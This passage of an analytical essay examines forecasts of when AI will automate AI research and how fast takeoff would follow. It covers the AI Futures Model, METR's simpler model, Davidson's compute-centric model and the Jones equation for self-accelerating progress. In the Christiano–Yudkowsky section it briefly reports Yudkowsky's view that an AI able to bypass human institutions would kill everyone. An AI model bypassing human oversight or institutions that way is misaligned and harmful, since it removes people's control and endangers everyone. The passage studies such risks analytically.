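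T is research taste, and β again reflects how much harder improvements become to find. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of A, then T is proportional to A^m and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β). When m is greater than β, each doubling is quicker than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits. With co-author Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the one before, but the doublings got faster in 38 per cent of his simulations.

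In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was around the start of 2030, and Lifland's was in the first half of 2032. Their medians for the time from the automated coder to superintelligence were about one and a half years and two years, respectively. Lifland's simulations gave a 43 per cent chance that this step would take less than three years, but he raised his own estimate to 60 per cent because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

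Both forecasters soon moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder in mid-2028, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved to mid-2030. One reason was the switch to METR's revised measurements.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the model again and relied less on time horizons. The model now gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In a simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,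 and gives a date of about May 2028.

Because the trend is exponential, the starting value affects this date less than one might expect. A METR study of developers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the true uplift in August 2026 was 1.04 and the other two estimates were right, the automated coder would arrive in 2030.

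The doubling time is harder to defend. Anthropic's staff surveys put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of its coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also noted that people struggle to judge such effects. Kokotajlo's five-month estimate allows for some of these problems, but he chose it partly in deference to colleagues' impressions.

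The project also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and its members were surprised that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the automated coder. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in 2025, and judged that progress was running at about 75 per cent of the scenario's speed, which would bring the automated coder in mid-2027.

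In August, the forecasters' dates moved only slightly earlier overall. The predicted takeoff became somewhat slower because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before benefiting from a better algorithm. The project also clarified that its forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR found that one of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He built a model with eight parameters that doesn't use time horizons at all, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). It has two equations:

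dA/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/(C × A))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. In the first equation, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the human effort on each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help. In the second equation, f rises with effective compute, C × A. f is 50 per cent when effective compute reaches E₅₀, and it approaches but never reaches 100 per cent.

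The median simulation reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032. Most of the uncertainty comes from β and from v, which sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Kwa let 1/v range from 1.5 to 4.2. Over that range, raising automation from 50 to 99 per cent requires a thousandfold to 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. This would take 2.7 to 7.5 years at the growth rates he assumed for early 2026, about 13-fold a year.

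In Kwa's model, 99 per cent automation came after 2036 only if v was low and β was high. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless people deliberately slow progress or it stalls. For it to stall, growth in compute and staff would have to slow around 2030, and laboratories would have to find neither new methods nor anything else worth spending more resources on. But he calls his inputs educated guesses, some taken from other timeline models, and he can't test the model on past data because AI did so little research before 2025. The model is useful mainly for showing that a forecast can reach an early date without extrapolating time horizons.

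### Test tasks and real research

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most research lacks. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeded at their employees' own tasks. He found 80 per cent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 33 times higher for OpenAI and 41 times higher for Google.

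Part of the gap comes from how people define task length. METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert in the area may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the OpenAI gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam also raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so both sides of the comparison are uncertain.

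If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would only delay automated research by five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. A widening gap would be stronger evidence against an early date for automated research. However, employees may give better models harder work of the same nominal length, which would make progress look slower than it was.

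A task can also count as a success when people helped the AI complete it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

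In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but one would expect this result if coding were improving faster than research taste.

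### How much research AI does now

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. The share might also rise because cheap AI labour encourages the company to do more of the work that Claude can lead, even if people still do all the most valuable research.

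Kwa's model assumes that AI could already do 25 to 50 per cent of AI research tasks in January 2026, when Claude probably led less than 1 per cent of them. Both figures could be right, since AI may be able to do many separate tasks before it can lead a project. But a forecaster who used one figure in place of the other would get the starting point badly wrong.

The rate of progress is a more direct measure of the benefit. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI's help with research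 accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had roughly doubled. If both figures are accurate, faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa similarly argues that a large rise in how much code a company writes needn't bring an equal rise in research, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

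METR's findings surprised some forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI.

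The doubling in pace is therefore better established than its cause. The cause matters more for a forecast, because a speedup from a burst of spending will end when the money runs out, while a speedup from AI's help with research should grow as AI improves.

### Whether present methods are enough

All these extrapolations assume that large language models, with ever more training, can do every part of AI research. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls such models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text lack a model of the physical world that they could use to plan.

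Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims of this sort, because AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another over the past decade. He takes two of them more seriously. Current models don't keep learning from experience as a person does in a new job, and they need far more examples than people do to learn something. He suspects that AI could speed up research dramatically without solving either problem, and that the faster research would then help solve them.

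The forecasts of automated AI research could therefore come true even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence. AI research happens on computers, and much of it produces results that a program can check. A model with a poor grasp of the physical world might be able to do this research, but it would probably need to judge which questions are worth asking.

Recent evidence on learning in unfamiliar situations weakens the sceptics' case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments whose rules the AI has to work out for itself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using tools that OpenAI had designed, scored 99.9 per cent in September 2026 and needed about half as many actions per level as people did. With neutral software instead, it scored 62.7 per cent. The organisers called the result a "meaningful step change", but they don't regard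 it as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable in ways that the real world isn't.

Evidence about judgement is more mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design a useful evaluation. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, so judgement may improve more slowly than coding while companies depend on that method. We can't tell from these tests whether judgement will catch up, because they cover only one generation of models.

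### What would settle it

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if good measurements of uplift existed. Randomised trials every six months, in which engineers do some tasks with AI and others without it, would provide these measurements. His August estimates imply an uplift of 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. If trials still found an uplift below 2 at the end of 2027, his date for the automated coder would be years too early.

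OpenAI and Google could rerun old and new models on the same sample of internal tasks to show whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is a constant delay. Using the same tasks would remove the effect of employees giving better models harder work. If the 80 per cent horizon on those tasks doubled every four months, that would support the forecasts in the table, shifted later by a year or two. A horizon that stayed under an hour through 2027 would count heavily against them.

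The test of research taste is whether experts accept AI's work without knowing who produced it. METR could repeat its evaluation-design task with each new generation of models, and researchers could repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with dozens of papers. If scores on checkable tasks kept rising for two or three generations while experts still rejected almost everything that required judgement, that would be good evidence that present methods lack something research needs. If experts instead began accepting research questions chosen by AI as often as those chosen by their colleagues, the objection would be much weaker for AI research, though it might still apply to robots.

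The cause of Anthropic's acceleration will be easier to identify if growth in its spending on staff and compute slows. Progress should then stay well above its old rate if AI is responsible, but slow too if spending is.

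## The gap between partial and full automation

If AI can already do a quarter or more of the tasks in AI research, as Kwa assumes, the length of takeoff depends largely on how much harder the remaining tasks are. If they are only slightly harder, full automation will follow so quickly that the world has little time to change first. If they are much harder, AI could do much of people's work, but not all of it, for many years.

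### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano, who proposed the test for slow takeoff based on doublings of world output, expects AI to transform the economy before it can do everything. He reasons that a slightly weaker version of a very powerful AI would be easier to build and almost as useful. AI that makes research 50 per cent faster should therefore arrive before AI that makes it ten times faster, and companies will use it as soon as it is profitable. By the time AI could replace every researcher, economic growth would already be far above its usual rate. Christiano thinks most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

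Yudkowsky (2021) accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a powerful one, but denies that it will be almost as useful. If a powerful AI depends on 20 ideas, one built with 19 of them may have far less than 95 per cent of its ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, relied mostly on known methods, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played. The first nuclear reactor was nearly the same pile of materials an hour before it sustained a chain reaction.

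Yudkowsky adds that obstacles outside the technology can limit its effects. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if testing and approval take months. He therefore expects world output to stay near its trend until an AI can bypass human institutions altogether, at which point he expects it to kill everyone.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what human evolution implies. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have come nowhere near building a spaceship. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that a small change to a brain can open up many new abilities at once, and that AI developers may come across a similar change. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers select every AI model for it, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Human evolution does show that a sudden jump in abilities is possible,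 but it is a single example from a very different process, so it is weak evidence of how likely AI is to make the same jump.

*foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* gives a later version of the missing-piece argument, in which an AI that learns without imitating people would need to be nearly superintelligent before it was useful at all. A commenter objected that developers could get useful systems much earlier by combining the new learning method with imitation or with existing language models. That is a good objection if the methods combine well, but nobody can check this until someone finds the new method.

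Christiano's view implies that AI will add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output before it can do all cognitive work, while Yudkowsky's implies that it won't. Rising AI revenue is evidence for Christiano's view, but its strength depends on what the other side predicted. Suppose someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks that AI revenue will first peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold range equally likely. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out four of the six ranges, so an observer who began evenly split should then favour the gradual view by three to one. However, someone who thinks language models lack something that full automation requires might still expect them to earn as much as other successful software, and would have no reason to change their mind until revenue reached the trillions.

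The two men did find one nearer-term prediction they disagreed on. In 2021 Christiano gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, a result that favoured Yudkowsky by about four to one on those figures. But Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic effect, so the result is better evidence that abilities can rise suddenly than that the economy will stay on trend.

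### Davidson's model: the distance

Davidson's 2023 model quantifies how much harder full automation is than partial automation. Like Cotra, he starts from how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms. In Open Philanthropy's long summary of the study, his best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP for AI able to do all cognitive tasks and 10³² for AI able to do 20 per cent of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible, based on several kinds of indirect evidence.

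| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in early 2023 | Even 300 times more compute would probably not have been enough for 20% of tasks | Less than 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 used about 300 times the compute, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Human brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute | About 2 |
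| Length of lessons | Ten-second lessons might be enough for 20% of tasks, while the rest need lessons lasting a month | More than 5 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | AI that can take over part of a job without a reorganisation may nearly be able to do all of it | Smaller than otherwise |

None of this evidence is strong. The figure for brains comes from a finding that a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, and Davidson admits he extrapolates very far from it. The figure also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. The comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 at least concerns AI, but it depends on his impression of how much better GPT-3 was.

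### The speed

Davidson then estimates how quickly developers will cross the gap. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add. He first left out help from AI. Developers could cover about one order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run, which they can do quickly but only up to a limit. Better algorithms, better chips and growing world spending on chips would together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude would therefore take (4 − 1)/0.4, or 7.5 years. When he modelled human investment in more detail and included further delays, the estimate rose to about 12 years.

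AI shortens the time between partial and full automation by doing some of the research itself. As in Kwa's model, automating a share *x* of research tasks frees people for the rest, multiplying research by 1/(1 − x). AI can also do much more of the automated tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit the benefit. Davidson assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds, so even unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks could multiply research by at most 1/(1 − x)³.

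| Share of tasks AI does | Smallest increase in research | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

A simple calculation shows how much time this saves. Let u be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, which falls from 0.8 to 0 during takeoff. If u falls by one unit per period, takeoff lasts 0.8 periods. If AI's help instead makes the speed 1/u, then:

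du/dt = −1/u, so the time needed is u²/2 = 0.8²/2 = 0.32

The crossing is 2.5 times faster. In the full model, AI's help cuts takeoff from about 12 years to five.

The three-year median comes from 10,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. It is shorter than five years partly because Davidson discarded combinations of inputs in which AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy in 2023, and these often had wide gaps. In some simulations, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so AI was speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20 per cent of tasks in the economy.

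### The probabilities

Davidson adjusted the simulated results for factors the model leaves out. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI abilities might jump. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30 per cent to allow for delays such as gathering data and moving staff to new work. His blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives the resulting probabilities, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, and shows how they would change if AGI needed much less compute.

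| Takeoff lasts less than | If his median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP | If it is about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 40% |
| Three years | 50% | 70% |
| Ten years | 80% | 90% |

A lower compute requirement for full automation makes takeoff faster for two reasons. First, it limits the gap between partial and full automation. If AI needs more than 10²⁷ FLOP to do 20 per cent of tasks, as Davidson thinks, and 10³¹ FLOP is enough for all of them, the gap is less than four orders of magnitude. Second, developers would still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run when takeoff starts, so they could increase that share quickly.

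Davidson's probabilities are for takeoff measured by tasks across the whole economy. His median is five years when takeoff is measured from AI that could automate 20 per cent of AI research to AI that could automate all of it. That measure starts earlier, when AI contributes less to its own development.

For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the remaining research. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years. A forecaster who argues for a slow takeoff because partial automation will come early should therefore also expect AGI sooner.

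### Crossing four orders of magnitude

If effective compute grows m-fold each year, the time needed to cross a gap of G orders of magnitude is:

T = G / log₁₀(m)

Davidson thinks that effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow 100-fold. A gap of four orders of magnitude would take 5.7 years to cross at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. The width of the gap adds even more uncertainty than the growth rate. At 100-fold growth, a gap of one order of magnitude would take six months to cross, and a gap of eight would take four years. At fivefold growth, a gap of eight would take more than 11 years.

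If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as in the earlier calculation for 2030, the largest run would pass his lower threshold, the equivalent of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, around 2028. It would pass his upper threshold, 10³⁶, around 2032. If AI in 2029 still couldn't readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, the lower threshold would probably be too low. This comparison is rough because progress on benchmarks may overstate progress towards doing every job.

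### Is 20 per cent of tasks measurable?

Nobody has a list of the economy's cognitive tasks showing which ones AI could readily automate, so Davidson estimated the share from AI's market value. That value was between $10 billion and $100 billion in early 2023, and he inferred that AI could automate less than 1 per cent of the tasks. By the same method, AI that could automate 20 per cent would be worth about $10 trillion a year. But sales measure how much people use AI, while his 20 per cent milestone depends on how much they could readily use it.

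The percentage also doesn't show how close AI is to full automation. Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without getting close to a machine that could do the rest. AI might reach 20 per cent in a similar way, through many narrow successes.

One way around this problem is to describe the world at fixed times before full automation. In Davidson's median results, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. If efficiency now triples every year, it already doubles about every 0.6 years, which, taken literally, would put full automation less than two years away. More likely, his starting rate of one doubling every 2.5 years was too slow. The amount by which progress has sped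 up is therefore a better guide to how close full automation is than its current speed.

Davidson estimates that if AI could do 40 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. METR's best guess implies that AI's help made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Davidson's estimate, AI would then be doing a little under 40 per cent of the company's research tasks. He thought this could happen around the time AI could automate 20 per cent of the economy, so takeoff on his measure may already be starting. But this inference relies on one company, an uncertain explanation for its acceleration, and a guess about how research translates into progress.

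### Uneven abilities

A single quantity of effective compute can't show which tasks will be hard to automate. AI has an advantage where training data are plentiful, answers are easy to check or memory matters, and a disadvantage where mistakes have serious consequences. It might therefore do half of all tasks long before it can do the last few. Some benchmarks that Davidson examined seemed likely to need about 10,000 times as much compute as others, and he expected tasks across the economy to vary even more. Chess and Go programs took decades to go from human amateur to champion level.

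Davidson allows for this by giving some weight to wide gaps. He also argues that the relevant range is narrower than in those games, because employers mostly pay people who are already competent. And if AI did 90 per cent of research tasks, people could put ten times as much effort into each of the others, so the hardest tasks might be automated soon afterwards. The extra effort would not help if the remaining tasks depended on waiting for something, such as the results of a long experiment.

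Uneven progress across abilities makes a gap that is both narrow and gradual less plausible. If abilities rise at very different times, partial automation should last a long time, as Christiano expects. A short takeoff is more likely if many tasks depend on the same few missing abilities, such as learning on the job, because one advance would make all those tasks possible at once. Davidson gives about a 6 per cent chance to a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He is therefore much less confident than Yudkowsky that there is a missing piece, and his model can represent one only as a very narrow gap.

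AI may also compensate for less training by spending longer on each problem. OpenAI found that generating 100 answers to each mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The method works best where good answers are easy to recognise, so it may do little for the tasks that are hardest for AI.

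### What GATE added

Davidson had to assume how investors would behave. In his model they "wake up" when AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and spending then grows at rates he chose by looking at cases such as American defence research after the Second World War. In 2025 Epoch AI, which had programmed his simulation, released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which calculates investment instead of assuming it.

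In GATE, a larger effective training run lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the compute left for running AI determines how much of that work it does. Automation raises output. A single imaginary planner divides that output between current consumption and investment in machines, chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. More investment makes AI more capable, which raises output again. Building capacity very quickly costs extra, which limits sudden jumps in investment. Users can also add investor uncertainty or the cost of moving workers to new tasks.

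GATE can therefore show how expected profits from full automation would bring investment forward, before AI has automated much. Its default settings would justify far more investment than companies were making in 2025. Perhaps companies underinvested, couldn't expect to keep most of the benefits, or doubted that full automation was as close as the settings imply. GATE can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't estimate the gap independently, because users have to enter how much effective compute full automation needs and how the share of automated tasks rises as compute approaches that level.

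### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful evidence would come from testing successive models on a fixed sample of cognitive tasks from across the economy, with more weight on tasks that employers spend more on. Researchers could record how much effective compute AI needed to do each task profitably. If each tenfold increase in effective compute added 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI could do, going from 20 to 100 per cent would take four such increases. It would take two if each added 40 points, and eight if each added ten. The last tasks may be harder, so these figures would probably be too low, but even a rough estimate of this rate would be better evidence than brain sizes.

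It would also help to know whether AI needs to train on very long tasks to be able to do them. Developers could train models only on tasks lasting up to a day, then test them on projects that take people several months. If the models improved on both at a similar rate, the main argument for a gap of more than five orders of magnitude would be much weaker.

Employers could test how hard it is to automate part of a job by giving the same AI to teams that keep their usual procedures and teams that redesign their work around it. If only the redesigned teams benefited, firms couldn't readily use AI for parts of jobs until it could nearly do whole jobs, so the gap between partial and full automation would be narrower. If both benefited about equally, firms could readily use much weaker AI, and the gap would be wider.

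## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Once AI does most AI research, progress could keep speeding up, or it could jump to a faster pace and then slow down again. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that it would keep speeding up. He wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

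AI that designs better AI won't necessarily keep speeding up progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, and every doubling of its efficiency doubles the amount of research it does in a month. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, and the first takes a month, the second takes a month and a half and the third two and a quarter months, so progress keeps slowing down. If each doubling requires only one and a half times as much research, the second takes three-quarters of a month and the third just over half a month. An endless series of doublings would then fit into four months, although physical limits would stop it first.

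Many technologies help improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. Yet steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort, according to work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

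### The Jones equation

Economists often describe this race between effort and difficulty with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ shows how well people can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. As before, β reflects how much harder improvements become to find. The returns to research are:

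r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far quadruples efficiency. In the example above, with λ at 1, r is 0.63 if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, and 1.7 if it takes 1.5 times as much.

Forecasters can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. The growth rate of A is θ × R^λ × A^(−β), which stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, r therefore equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

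Measuring those growth rates is harder. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that the best method depends on the field, and use the chess program Stockfish as a case study. Their work and a later report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson both suggest that software progress accelerates by itself only if better software increases research effort.

### Three links in the loop

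While people still do part of the research, the condition for acceleration has to include how much AI contributes. Cunningham and colleagues derive one with three terms:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Each of these three effects can be expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. If it is less than 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows unless companies keep adding people and compute.

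Cunningham and his co-authors set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Models score about 4.5 points higher when trained with twice the compute, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps just as much. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the third term is 6.5.

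The second term, x, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The condition is then:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be greater than about 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. If that uplift is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point adds ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

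If λ is 1 and the loop is that strong, a company with fixed staff and chips would take 1.4 times as long to achieve each doubling of efficiency as the one before. Without help from AI, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

### How far the 0.56 could be wrong

The calculation treats a fourfold uplift in staff productivity as a fourfold increase in research effort, but research also requires compute. If staff account for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute (σ) is 1, the same uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.19.

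Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the response to each new point climbed steadily from zero to 17 per cent, the average would still be about 9 per cent, but the latest models would be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The returns to research are uncertain too. The threefold annual growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold annual growth across all stages. If research effort still triples each year, r becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the strength of the loop rises from 0.56 to 1.2. But effort may now be growing faster, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute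 used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The third term may be too high, because it comes from models that used more compute, not from better algorithms on the same compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. So some improvements may do little until a company has more chips. But researchers may have found few improvements for small models because companies kept building larger ones. AI working with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for improvements to small models.

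Even if the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration now, it may weaken later. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's compute a thousandfold would not quite halve the total, and progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other part. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

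In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 0.56 figure is therefore weak evidence that the loop is still below the threshold, and it provides little information about next year's models.

### Full automation with a fixed number of chips

If AI does all the research, the three-term condition becomes simpler. An algorithm that does the same work with half the compute lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to A, so the second and third terms multiply to 1. Replacing R with A in the Jones equation gives:

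growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual model therefore predicts an explosion if algorithms have historically improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown.

This version assumes that no other input limits the AI researchers, but they would have to share a fixed amount of experiment compute. If AI labour has an elasticity of one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and acceleration requires r to exceed 3. A lower σ would make acceleration harder still.

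The model also treats smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of compute.

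Another problem with the Jones equation is that, with enough AI researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes. In practice, experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of software limits how much progress additional researchers can add at any moment, but this version is harder to estimate from data.

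### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways. The first compared the number of published papers, as a measure of research effort, with software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but very uncertain.

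They then used OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, and using natural logarithms, the calculation is:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

If research effort included only staff and not compute, r would be 1.3, so the choice of what counts as effort is enough to move r across the threshold.

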